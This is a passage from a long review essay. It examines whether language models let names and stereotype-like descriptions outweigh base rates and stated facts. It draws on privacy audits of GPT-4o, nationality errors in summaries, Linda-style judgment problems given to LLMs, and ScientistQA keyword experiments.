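GPT-4o's accuracy seems to have depended less on whether a fact was online than on how easy it was to guess. Of the 30 people who tested their occupation, 25 said it was online, yet GPT-4o was right about only two. None of the eight people who tested the number of people they had killed said it was online, but GPT-4o was right about seven of them, presumably by answering zero.

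Staufer and Morehouse put more weight on recall. GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the others. They take this as a sign that inference is not the whole explanation. But the facts that people had online were often easy, such as their gender. Even if being online had made no difference to accuracy within any feature, the mix of features in the paper's results would still have produced accuracies of about 54% and 38%. That accounts for roughly half of the gap, and recall may explain some of the rest.

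Two other comparisons are consistent with guessing from names. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was also no higher for people with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common names (50.0%), although a rare name should make it easier to retrieve facts about the right person. Neither comparison controls for which features people chose. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that they can't tell from the answers alone where the answers came from.

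### Comparing the audit with the commonest answer

An accuracy of 77% or 94% means little unless we know how accurate a model would be if it gave everyone the same answer. Staufer and Morehouse don't report this baseline, but their description of the sample allows rough estimates for six features. These estimates use all 303 participants, so they may be somewhat off for the people who chose a particular feature.

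| Feature | GPT-4o's top answer right | Estimated score for the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 (94%) | 62% (male) |
| Native language | 43 of 56 (77%) | About 20% (Portuguese) |
| Citizenship | 18 of 29 (62%) | About 20% (Portuguese) |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 (63%) | Close to 100% (English) |
| Academic degree | 4 of 23 (17%) | 38% (bachelor's) |
| Field of work | 1 of 15 (7%) | 22% (technology) |

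GPT-4o easily beat the baseline on gender, native language and citizenship, the features that are easiest to infer from a name. It did worse than the baseline on degrees and fields of work, which are hard to infer from a name, and on languages spoken, because all participants had to be fluent in English.

The 84% for sexual orientation may not be impressive. If nine in ten of the people who tested it were heterosexual, always giving that answer would score 90%. The scores for eye and hair colour are also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report how common each answer was, and two or three colours might cover most of a sample that was 89% White.

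Staufer and Morehouse checked whether GPT-4o was simply giving the majority answer for gender, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour. Its accuracy stayed fairly high for less common answers such as blue eyes, which they argue is hard to explain by naive guessing. They call the analysis exploratory.

The hint could also explain why "blue" came first. The random fragments contained either a consonant and a vowel or two vowels, so none could match the start of "blue", "brown" or "green", which all begin with two consonants. GPT-4o could therefore see "bl" after a sentence about eye colour only if the participant had entered an answer starting with those letters, usually "blue". Five such queries out of 105 could be enough to put "blue" first if the other answers were scattered.

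The hint was less helpful for native language because "Po" fits both Polish and Portuguese, probably the two most common native languages in the sample. GPT-4o still needed the name to choose between them, so native language is the best evidence in the audit that a model can infer something about an ordinary person from a name.

The low scores for degrees and fields of work are weak evidence that GPT-4o neglects base rates. The method pushes a model away from common answers, because "technology" doesn't naturally complete a random fragment such as "ka". Asking GPT-4o a plain question, once with the name and once without it, would avoid both this problem and the hint.

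### The origins of wrong names on SimpleQA

Ming and colleagues also looked at the reverse case, in which the model has to supply the name. They took the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose correct answer is a person's name and asked whether a model that can't recall, say, a Japanese name tends to give an English one. They concentrated on GPT-4o because Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 60% of the questions. GPT-4o got 33.6% right, somewhat below its 38–40% on the full set.

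Ming and colleagues used their classifier to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong ones into 12 groups by origin. The mix of origins was largely the same in both sets. GPT-4o's accuracy differed considerably between groups, and it was not highest for English names, the largest group. They conclude that the unequal accuracy is a greater concern than any shift in the origins of the wrong names.

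The result counts against a general tendency to give English names. If GPT-4o often gave English names when it failed to recall the right one, they would make up a larger share of its wrong answers than of the correct ones. The test would probably miss a weak tendency, because the classifier puts only about 80% of names in the right group.

But the result is weak evidence about stereotypes, because a question often suggests where the person comes from. If a model answers questions about Japanese prizes by inventing Japanese winners, its wrong answers will have much the same mix of origins as the correct ones. Those guesses could be sensible, because most winners of Japanese prizes are presumably Japanese. Guessing from the question also fits the earlier finding that models tend to be more confident on SimpleQA when the question and answer often share Wikipedia articles.

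A model could get every exception wrong and still produce the correct number of names of each origin. Suppose 90 of 100 questions about Japan have Japanese names as answers and 10 have Italian ones, and the proportions are reversed for 100 questions about Italy. The correct answers then include 100 Japanese and 100 Italian names. A model that always invents a Japanese name for Japan and an Italian name for Italy also produces 100 of each, but it gets the origin wrong in all 20 exceptions.

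Comparing the origin of each name the model gives with the origin of the correct name would show whether it relies too heavily on the country in the question. The most useful questions would be those where the correct name doesn't match that country, such as one about a Brazilian who won a Japanese prize. If the model nearly always gave Japanese names for such questions about Japanese prizes, it would be following the country cue, and its confidence would show whether it was giving that cue too much weight.

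### Summaries that contradict the article

In all these tests, the model may have had no better evidence than the name or the question. But a model summarizing an article can use what the article says. If the article says that a footballer named Minh Nguyen is French, a summary that calls him Vietnamese because of his name is wrong, however common the name is in Vietnam.

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord had earlier found, in *You are grounded!*, that changing a person's given name could change a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions. They linked this to famous people. Models wrote noticeably different endings for "Donald is a" than for the same phrase with other names, and those endings were often negative. As with the invented Nina Schopenhauer, the association comes from one famous person with the name.

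Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, replaced the person's name in biographical articles with one associated with another nationality, leaving the other details unchanged. Models that had learned to associate names with nationalities in pretraining carried those associations into their summaries of the articles, where they appeared as false statements about the person.

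Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, used the same 71,763 altered articles to test a way of reducing these errors. They trained two older models, BART-large and Flan-T5 base, to summarise news, and compared ordinary training with two alternatives. They counted an error when a summary gave a different nationality from the article. The table shows the percentage of articles with an error, by the region associated with the name.

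| Model and training | American | African | European | Asian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 13.41 | 5.61 |
| BART, with paraphrased articles added | 1.08 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 8.69 | 3.96 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 4.42 | 1.76 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 2.39 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 0.72 |

With ordinary training, BART gave the wrong nationality in about one in seven summaries of articles with Asian names. In one example, it called the same footballer Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen. The rate includes any summaries that mentioned no nationality, so BART may have been wrong more often when it did mention one.

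This is the clearest case of a name outweighing a stated fact about the person. The measure counts all wrong nationalities, even those that don't fit the name. But only the names had changed, and random mistakes are unlikely to produce such large differences between regions.

Those differences are harder to explain by typicality alone. Many African names are strong cues to nationality, yet BART made few errors with them. Its pretraining data may have included too few of these names for it to associate them with particular countries. If so, a name has to be both distinctive and common enough in the pretraining data to override the text, and the names of the most obscure people might override it less often.

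Flan-T5 made this error less than a seventh as often as BART, even though it is the smaller model. It had already been trained to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks, which may have taught it to stay closer to the text. Today's chatbots have had much more training of that kind, so BART's rates are a poor guide to how often they make this error.

AdvSumm works by making training harder. A summariser of this type first converts the article into vectors and then writes the summary from them. At each training step, AdvSumm nudges the vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error:

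*e′* = *e* + ε · sign(∂L/∂*e*)

Here *e* is the original set of vectors, L is the model's error on the correct summary, and ε sets the size of the nudge. The model must then produce the correct summary from the altered vectors, which should make it less sensitive to small input changes, such as a different name. The method uses no information about names or nationalities.

AdvSumm cut BART's overall error rate by about two-thirds, but it also reduced the summaries' word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-1 fell from 43.5 to 40.0). Flan-T5 had less room to improve, and its overall rate barely changed.

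## Psychology's judgment problems given to language models

Audits of real names show that models use a name as evidence, but not whether they give it too much weight. Psychologists devised several problems to test people for this error, and researchers have since given many of these problems to language models. Early chatbots often made the same errors as people. Newer models make fewer errors on the familiar problems, but changing a few words can bring the errors back.

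### What each problem measures

In the best-known problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. People then judge whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely than the first. Yet 85% of respondents chose it, according to Suri and colleagues. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

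Some respondents may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) point out in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that the fallacy has survived rewording meant to prevent such misunderstandings.

The Linda problem is easy to score because the answer doesn't depend on how many bank tellers or feminists there are. For the same reason, it can't measure how much weight someone gives to a base rate. The engineers and lawyers problem measures that by keeping the description fixed and changing the base rate, which people almost entirely ignored.

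Unlike those two problems, the Tom W. problem directly shows what people rely on instead, because one group's rankings by probability almost exactly matched another group's rankings by similarity.

### Early chatbots

When Suri and colleagues first tried the Linda problem on ChatGPT, it consistently chose the conjunction. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had corrected it through training on human feedback. In an informal test in *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023), ChatGPT also correctly answered a version about a 33-year-old called Marta. The researchers wondered whether it had reasoned its way to the answer or was imitating people who knew it.

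Suri and colleagues therefore wrote a new problem, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café. Respondents choose whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 trials, and 10 of 20 people did. These samples aren't equivalent, because the human answers came from 20 different people and ChatGPT's came from repeating one prompt. *Meaningless is better* (2024) used the same problem, and reports that models reason better when meaningless strings replace the words that can trigger the bias. This suggests that the content of the description contributes to the error.

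*Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 202 problems, 49 taken directly from earlier psychology papers and the rest adapted. GPT-3.5 got 34.7% right, GPT-4 31.2%, Llama 2-70B 27.2% and PaLM 2 14.8%. The models did much better when asked about the same statistical principles in abstract form, and a hint about the relevant principle raised GPT-4's score to 46.5%. The models generally did better on base-rate problems than on conjunction problems.

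The scores probably overstate the bias. GPT-4 often asked for more information when a question was ambiguous, and the researchers marked this as wrong even though the request was sometimes reasonable. In one problem, most residents of a city cycle and a few drive, and people often assume that drivers care more about the environment. The model has to say whether a resident who cares about the environment is more likely to cycle or drive, but it gets no numbers. The official answer is "cycle", which would be wrong if very few cyclists cared and nearly all drivers did.

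Most models answered "cycle", but many of them reasoned that cyclists care more about the environment, which contradicts the question. They were marked correct for answers based on a stereotype, as BERT may have been for Jean Marais's native language. When similar questions mentioned boys and girls, the models followed the stated assumption more reliably. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because developers had trained them to be careful with sensitive subjects. Questions about nationality might have a similar effect.

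Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, asked language models whether Mahesh, who is extremely smart and great at mental arithmetic, is more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The base rate clearly decides the answer. Fewer than 100 people have ever won the medal, so even if all of them were great at mental arithmetic and only one police officer in 1,000 were, the officers with that skill would greatly outnumber the medallists. Most of the models, including GPT-4o mini, chose the medallist, but the larger GPT-4o chose the police officer.

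### Recognising a familiar problem

A correct answer to a famous problem may come from memory. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from the psychology literature, including ten about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five that way and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models are better at identifying the statistical truth. But larger models also memorise more of their training text, which is likely to include discussions of these questions.

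Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tried to separate reasoning from recognition by changing details that don't affect the logic. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on matched pairs of problems and counted the pairs in which a model got only one version right:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

Here n₂₁ is the number of pairs in which the model answered only the altered version correctly, and n₁₂ is the number in which it answered only the original correctly. If the change made no difference, z should be close to zero. With 60 pairs of one kind and 20 of the other, z would be about 4.5, which is very unlikely by chance.

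In one experiment, the models saw a solved example before each question. When the researchers changed the name in the example from Linda to Bob, all the models did worse. The name Linda seems to have signalled that a question contained a conjunction fallacy, which is unrelated to what people called Linda are like.

Another experiment fits representativeness much better. In one problem, Kai is a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. Models were asked whether he was more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations. They generally did better on such problems when the added detail was a random one, such as learning to play the ukulele (an odd choice for Kai, since the instrument comes from Hawaii). Jiang and colleagues interpret the difference as a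 failure of genuine reasoning. Representativeness also predicts it, because a conjunction is tempting only when the added detail fits the description.

The models also did better when an ordinary name replaced a celebrity's, for example when Lauren replaced Taylor Swift in a question about a concert tour. That effect is closer to availability than to representativeness.

A more recent experiment shows how misleading the original Linda problem can be. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns quick decisions and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials, but got an adapted version, also about an occupation and membership of an activist group, wrong in all 500. Its confidence in the wrong answer averaged about 95% on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100% (certainty),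 which corresponds to a probability of 97–98%.

In 15,000 further trials on 30 conjunction problems, Jev made the error 54% of the time, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. It showed no bias on the original problem but gave only biased answers on the adapted version, so testing either one alone would have been misleading.

### Models that reason before answering

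Reviews and studies disagree about when the errors faded. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) describes work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which ChatGPT reasoned carefully about trick questions that earlier models had answered intuitively, though the questions did not include the Linda problem. It also cites a study by Palminteri and colleagues that used variants of the Linda problem and found heuristic reasoning in every model except GPT-4. But *CogBias* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates and made conjunction errors about as often as people do. Given how much Jev's results varied, these studies may disagree partly because they used different problems.

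Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, on questions about the 2020 US presidential election. They gave it the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 people from an earlier experiment and asked it to answer as that person would. The questions included how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio and how likely he was to win both Ohio and Missouri.

GPT-5 made a conjunction error in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. In almost all its errors, GPT-5 rated the conjunction as more likely than only one of its parts, which is the milder kind of error. People rated the conjunction above both parts in 37% of their errors. The 18.8% may overstate the problem, because even the smallest excess counted as an error and GPT-5 could see only its seven most recent answers.

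This is good evidence that GPT-5's probabilities are more coherent than people's, but the questions contained no description that resembled a stereotype. GPT-5 could pass this test and still overestimate the probability of a conjunction that fits someone's name. It had also probably learned who won each state, although it was instructed to answer as if the election had not happened.

Zhang and Ma (2026) provide more direct evidence about base rates in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They gave six models real people's earlier survey answers and asked the models to respond as those people to a series of psychology problems, including the engineer-lawyer problem. All six gave a lower probability that the person was an engineer when the group had 30 engineers than when it had 70, so they did not ignore the base rate as participants in the original experiment had.

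However, two versions of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 Max often just repeated the base rate. Suppose a description is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. The probability that the person is an engineer is then about 90% if 70 of the 100 people in the group are engineers, and 63% if 30 are. A model that answers 70% and 30% has changed its odds by the right factor, 5.44, but has ignored the description. A test that varies only the base rate would miss this error, so researchers need to vary the description too.

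Zhang and Ma tested DeepSeek models on 16 psychological effects. The newer V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, while the two versions of V3 reproduced seven each. V4-Flash may have more human-like biases, or it may be better at playing the person described in the prompt.

### Exaggerated and invented group differences

The problems about individuals rarely include a true measure of how strongly a trait is linked to a group. Political opinions are easier to check because surveys record what each party's supporters think. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models exaggerate political stereotypes.

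*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes models inventing differences between groups. People and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B, gave their associations with abstract paintings and inkblots, then predicted the associations of groups such as city people and country people. GPT-4o mini also tried to identify the group behind each set of associations from the words alone. For city and country people, it was right 51% of the time about people's own associations, which is chance level, and 75% about people's predictions. It was right 95% of the time about its own predictions, which had little to do with what either group had said.

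The instructions encouraged such differences by falsely stating that earlier research had found them. The models may have been following this premise, and people given the same premise also exaggerated, though less. The result still matters for obscure names, because a model that has learned nothing reliable about people with a rare surname might invent a typical one instead of exaggerating a real pattern.

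Another pattern may be sensible, though it looks like bias. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) described two imaginary communities to people and to nine models, including GPT-5.2. One community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. Most models preferred a teammate from the community with more deeds listed, and did so more strongly than people did.

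Mai and colleagues treat this as an illusion. But someone who starts with no opinion and applies Bayes' rule would estimate that 67.9% of deeds are good in the first community and 66.7% in the second, because the larger sample is stronger evidence. Even that small difference makes the first community the better choice every time, so, as with surnames, a consistent answer doesn't imply a distorted probability.

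### From descriptions to names

These results may not carry over to questions about obscure people. In the Linda problem, the experimenters wrote a description to fit a stereotype, and people may reasonably assume it was included because it matters. But a name is part of the question whether or not it is informative. A name is also much shorter than a description, so a model may give it less weight.

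A real person's name can trigger recall as well as a stereotype, whereas Linda's job cannot be recalled because she is invented. If a model answers "French" for an actor with an Italian-sounding name, it may not have relied on the stereotype, or it may simply have memorized the actor's nationality.

Some studies also tell the model to role-play, which might lead it to give the answer a person would be likely to give, including the error. Suri and colleagues told ChatGPT to "pretend to be an agent who can do anything" because it otherwise avoided definite answers, and other researchers ask models to answer as particular people. Someone who asks a chatbot where an obscure actor was born usually gives no such instruction.

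Names have an advantage for researchers, who can count how often speakers of each language have a particular kind of name and use those counts to calculate what a model should answer. In contrast, nobody knows exactly how much more common Linda's description is among feminists than among bank tellers.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to treating heuristics as defects. In his view, how good a simple rule is depends on the environment in which people use it, and cues that mislead people in a laboratory often work well in ordinary life. He also argued that the form of the problem matters, and *CogBias* cites his work with Ulrich Hoffrage, which found that people neglect base rates less when they see counts (such as 475 people out of 875) instead of probabilities.

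The objection is reasonable for names. Given only a name, GPT-5 could pick the right country out of 99 more than half the time, so guessing from the name is far better than not answering if any answer is useful. In the surname experiment, where all birthplaces were equally common, ignoring base rates would not have reduced the number of correct answers.

Tversky and Kahneman had never denied that heuristics are useful, but replied that they also produce large and predictable errors. In the Ceccaldi example, always answering "Italian" for an Italian-sounding name works well where French and Italian are equally common, but it is wrong more than half the time among French film actors. All the errors are about French speakers with Italian-sounding names, many of whom may come from families that emigrated. A rule that works well on average can also leave a model far too confident about these people.

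Gigerenzer's objection is relevant to whether a model should use names, which it usually should, but it doesn't settle whether a model adjusts when it learns that the population is different.

### A test with names

An experiment could test this directly by combining three kinds of people (known, obscure and invented) with two kinds of names, and by stating the base rate in only some of the questions. The model might have to say whether a film actor grew up speaking French or Italian. All the real actors would be native French speakers, half with French-sounding names and half with Italian-sounding ones. The invented actors would have similar names that match no real person.

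When the question states the base rate, it would say that someone picked the actor at random from a list of 100 actors, of whom either 95 or 50 grew up speaking French and the rest Italian. The test needs both base rates because a single one wouldn't show whether the model takes it into account. Researchers would record the model's answer, its stated confidence and, where possible, the probability it assigns to each language.

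If a model can recall that a known actor speaks French, it should answer "French" with high confidence, whatever the actor's name or the base rate. If it answers "Italian" for such actors when their names sound Italian, the name is overriding what the model has stored. The accounts make different predictions for obscure and invented actors about whom the model recalls nothing. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which 5% of French speakers and 80% of Italian speakers have Italian-sounding names, and treats all other names as French-sounding.

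| Name | French speakers on the list | Weighing name and base rate | Pure representativeness | Famous-answer default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-sounding | 95 of 100 | French, 99% | French, 83% | Better-known language |
| French-sounding | 50 of 100 | French, 83% | French, 83% | Better-known language |
| French-sounding | Not stated | French, if the model assumes that more than 17% speak it | French, 83% | Better-known language |
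| Italian-sounding | 95 of 100 | French, 54% | Italian, 94% | Better-known language |
| Italian-sounding | 50 of 100 | Italian, 94% | Italian, 94% | Better-known language |
| Italian-sounding | Not stated | French, only if the model assumes that more than 94% speak it | Italian, 94% | Better-known language |

The most informative case is an Italian-sounding name on a list of mostly French speakers. If the question omits the base rate, researchers would first have to ask about an unnamed actor to find out what base rate the model assumes. They could also ask, in a separate session, which language each name is typical of, and compare the typicality and probability judgments, as with Tom W.

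Real models will probably fall between these extremes, so it would be better to estimate how much weight each one gives to the evidence:

ln(odds of French) = c + a · ln(base-rate odds) + b · ln(L)

Here L is the frequency of such a name among French speakers divided by its frequency among Italian speakers. It is 4.75 for the French-sounding names and 1/16 for the Italian-sounding ones. A model that weighs everything correctly has a = b = 1 and c = 0. If the model relies only on representativeness, a is 0, and if it only repeats the base rate, b is 0. A constant preference for one language, such as defaulting to the famous answer, appears in c.

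For example, changing the list from 50 French speakers to 95 multiplies the base-rate odds by 19. If a language model's odds rise only fivefold, a is about 0.55, so the model uses the base rate but gives it too little weight. In the theory of Bordalo and colleagues, a stays at 1 but b rises above 1, because the distortion exaggerates the evidence from the name. The experiment could therefore distinguish neglect of the base rate from exaggeration of the stereotype, even when both produce the answer "Italian".

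Comparing obscure actors with invented ones would reveal partial recall. If the model answers "French" more often for real people with Italian-sounding names than for invented people with similar names, it has probably stored something about the real ones. The researchers would need many names, several wordings and both answer orders, since Jev's results show how much a single item can mislead. They should also run the questions with and without reasoning, and offer "I don't know" as an option in some of them, because a model might decline to answer about the people it would otherwise stereotype.

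## Descriptions that suggest one person and a fact that rules that person out

ScientistQA, a test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses real scientists, unlike the Linda problem, which describes an invented person. Each question gives a description that fits two scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. Models sometimes choose the excluded scientist even when they have learned that fact. Later experiments trace some of these errors to words that the model associates with the wrong scientist, which is different from applying a group stereotype.

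### Albert Einstein or Edward Witten

One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

To find such pairs, the researchers removed the names from structured profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and kept the pairs whose profiles were most alike. Gemini wrote a description and a decisive fact for each pair, and ChatGPT filtered out faulty questions, leaving 2,925. They then tested four models without web access, each with two settings for how much the model reasoned before answering.

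Error rates in these eight configurations ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, while random guessing would give 50%. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight made no errors and the worst got 3.38% wrong. So the models could nearly always apply the decisive fact when they could read the relevant information, but had trouble when they had to recall it from memory.

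A model answering from memory might fail because it never stored the fact or because it didn't use it. To tell which, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions about each pair in separate conversations, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did.

| Model and setting | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, when both probes were right | Share of all errors with both probes right |
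|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |

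Between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. The researchers conclude that many errors come from failing to use knowledge the model has.

That conclusion is stronger for some models than for others, because a model can pass a yes-or-no probe by luck. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 got exactly one probe right on 362 questions and chose the wrong scientist on 37% of them. If it guessed yes or no at random whenever it lacked a fact, it would also have passed both probes by luck on about 345 questions. At the same error rate, those questions would account for roughly 130 of the 159 errors it made with both probes right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation accounts for only about 18 of 74 such errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low overall error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates, but it still made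 dozens of errors when it apparently had the relevant facts.

All eight configurations chose the wrong scientist more often when they missed the probe about the wrong candidate (that Einstein did win the prize) than when they missed the probe about the right one. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 46% and 32%.

### A theorem about frequency

The researchers explain these errors with a mathematical model in which each candidate answer has an association behind it, learned from the training text. In simplified notation, their theorem is:

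odds of the wrong answer over the right one ≳ (*f*<sub>wrong</sub> / *f*<sub>right</sub>) × (*c*<sub>wrong</sub> / *c*<sub>right</sub>)

Here *f* is how often each association appeared in the training text, *c* is the probability that an association, once active, produces its answer, and ≳ means "at least approximately". If the wrong answer's association appeared 300 times, the right answer's appeared 100 times, and both are equally likely to produce their answers, the odds are 3 to 1 for the wrong answer, and the model gives it a probability of 75%.

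The theorem assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two candidates, nothing else in it changes the odds between them. This is a very strong assumption, because the prompt also contains the decisive fact, which is there to change those odds. Where the assumption holds, a model would choose the same scientist whether the question said that the person had never won the Nobel Prize or had won it. The models answered 63% to 97% of the questions correctly, so the assumption can't hold for most questions.

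A weaker version in the paper's appendix is more plausible. It assumes the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to a factor of B. The more frequent association is then sure to dominate only if its advantage exceeds B². If the prompt can change each weight tenfold, the advantage has to exceed 100 to 1. The researchers couldn't check whether their questions involved such imbalances, because the developers of all four models keep the training text private.

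A model that met the theorem's assumption would follow its prior odds and neglect the description. This is almost the reverse of representativeness, where a person neglects the prior odds in favor of the description. The model's prior odds also reflect how often people write something down, which can differ greatly from how often it is true, so they are not base rates in the usual sense.

### Why fame does not explain the errors

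In all eight configurations, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. If frequency drives the errors, one might expect the opposite. The researchers measured fame with a score that combined the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning chose wrongly on 17.4% of questions where the wrong candidate was more famous and on 34.2% of the rest. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the figures were 8.2% and 13.5%.

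A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people. To reject Einstein, a model needs to have learned that he won the Nobel Prize, which texts about him often mention. It is less likely to have learned about a lesser-known physicist's award. This would also explain why lacking the fact about the wrong candidate did more harm.

Models' better knowledge of famous people could cancel out a preference for them, and so hide it. The questions on which a model got exactly one probe right are a better test, because its answers to the probes did not determine which scientist to choose. The models chose the more famous scientist on 45% to 50% of these questions. The right answer was usually the less famous scientist, so a model with the same accuracy and no preference for fame would have chosen the more famous one about 43% to 48% of the time. These rates are close, so any default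 to the more famous scientist was small.

This weakens the case for a famous-answer default, but only for questions that name the candidates. The default depends on which answer the model comes up with first, and ScientistQA gives both names in the prompt. The questions about basketball players' birthplaces that GPT-3.5 got wrong listed no cities, so the model had to produce one, and a famous city may have had an advantage that it would lose in a choice between two. Also, because the fame score measures how well known a person is in general, it could miss a model connecting a particular award or university too strongly with one scientist. The researchers attribute the errors to such connections, but they did not measure them.

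### Removing one keyword

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tried to measure these connections directly. In their opening example, a model has to choose whether a description fits Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The description mentions the label Warner Bros. Records, which fits both musicians, and adds that the musician was not associated with the act All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model connects Warner Bros. Records more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this connection outweighed the fact about All-Stars.

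The researchers tested the idea on 1,084 ScientistQA questions for which the small open model Llama 3.1 8B had answered both probes correctly. It still chose the wrong scientist on 461 of them. The researchers looked for keywords in each description, such as an award or a university, and blanked out each keyword in turn by replacing its vectors with the average vector of the model's vocabulary. They then measured how far the model's preference between the two names moved, using the average log-probability of each name's tokens (the words or parts of words the model processes).

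Blanking a keyword shifted the preference by 0.453 on average when the model had answered wrongly, and by 0.500 when it had answered correctly. Blanking an unrelated stretch of the same length shifted it by 0.037 when the answer was wrong and by almost nothing when it was correct. A single phrase can therefore strongly influence the choice, but it does so about as much for correct answers as for wrong ones.

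The researchers also asked Llama for short descriptions of each scientist and counted how often a keyword came up. For the questions Llama had got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41.4% of descriptions of the scientist whose profile listed it and 7.8% of descriptions of the other scientist. For the questions it had got right, the figures were 38.5% and 6.5%. So strong associations are normal and don't show that an answer is wrong.

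Part of that difference comes from what the model knows about the scientists. Tong and colleagues kept only keywords that appeared in one scientist's profile and not in the other's, and a model should mention an award more often when describing the person who won it. They found about two such keywords per question, so many descriptions probably contained a detail, besides the decisive fact, that the profiles recorded for only one of the candidates. When that candidate was the wrong one, the model had a reason to choose that person, but the fact that excluded them should have outweighed it.

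What did distinguish errors was conflict. Two keywords pulled strongly in opposite directions in 19.3% of keyword pairs when Llama had answered wrongly, and in 13.7% when it had answered correctly. Tong and colleagues took 91 errors with such a conflict and had the model answer each question ten times under several conditions:

| Keyword blanked | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
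| The one supporting the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one supporting the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

The share of right answers stayed at 38.0% when the researchers blanked an unrelated phrase instead of the keyword that supported the wrong scientist. This is good evidence that particular words caused some of the errors. It can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers selected questions with strong opposing keywords. The model still chose the wrong scientist 45% of the time after the misleading keyword was removed, so something else must have contributed.

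Measures of uncertainty barely detect these errors. On questions for which Llama had learned both facts, three methods that compare repeated answers scored between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used the model's internal state and the effects of blanking out keywords scored 0.91. The three methods' low scores are consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that wrong answers look most like right ones when they depend strongly on the subject's name.

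### Changing how often a model reads something

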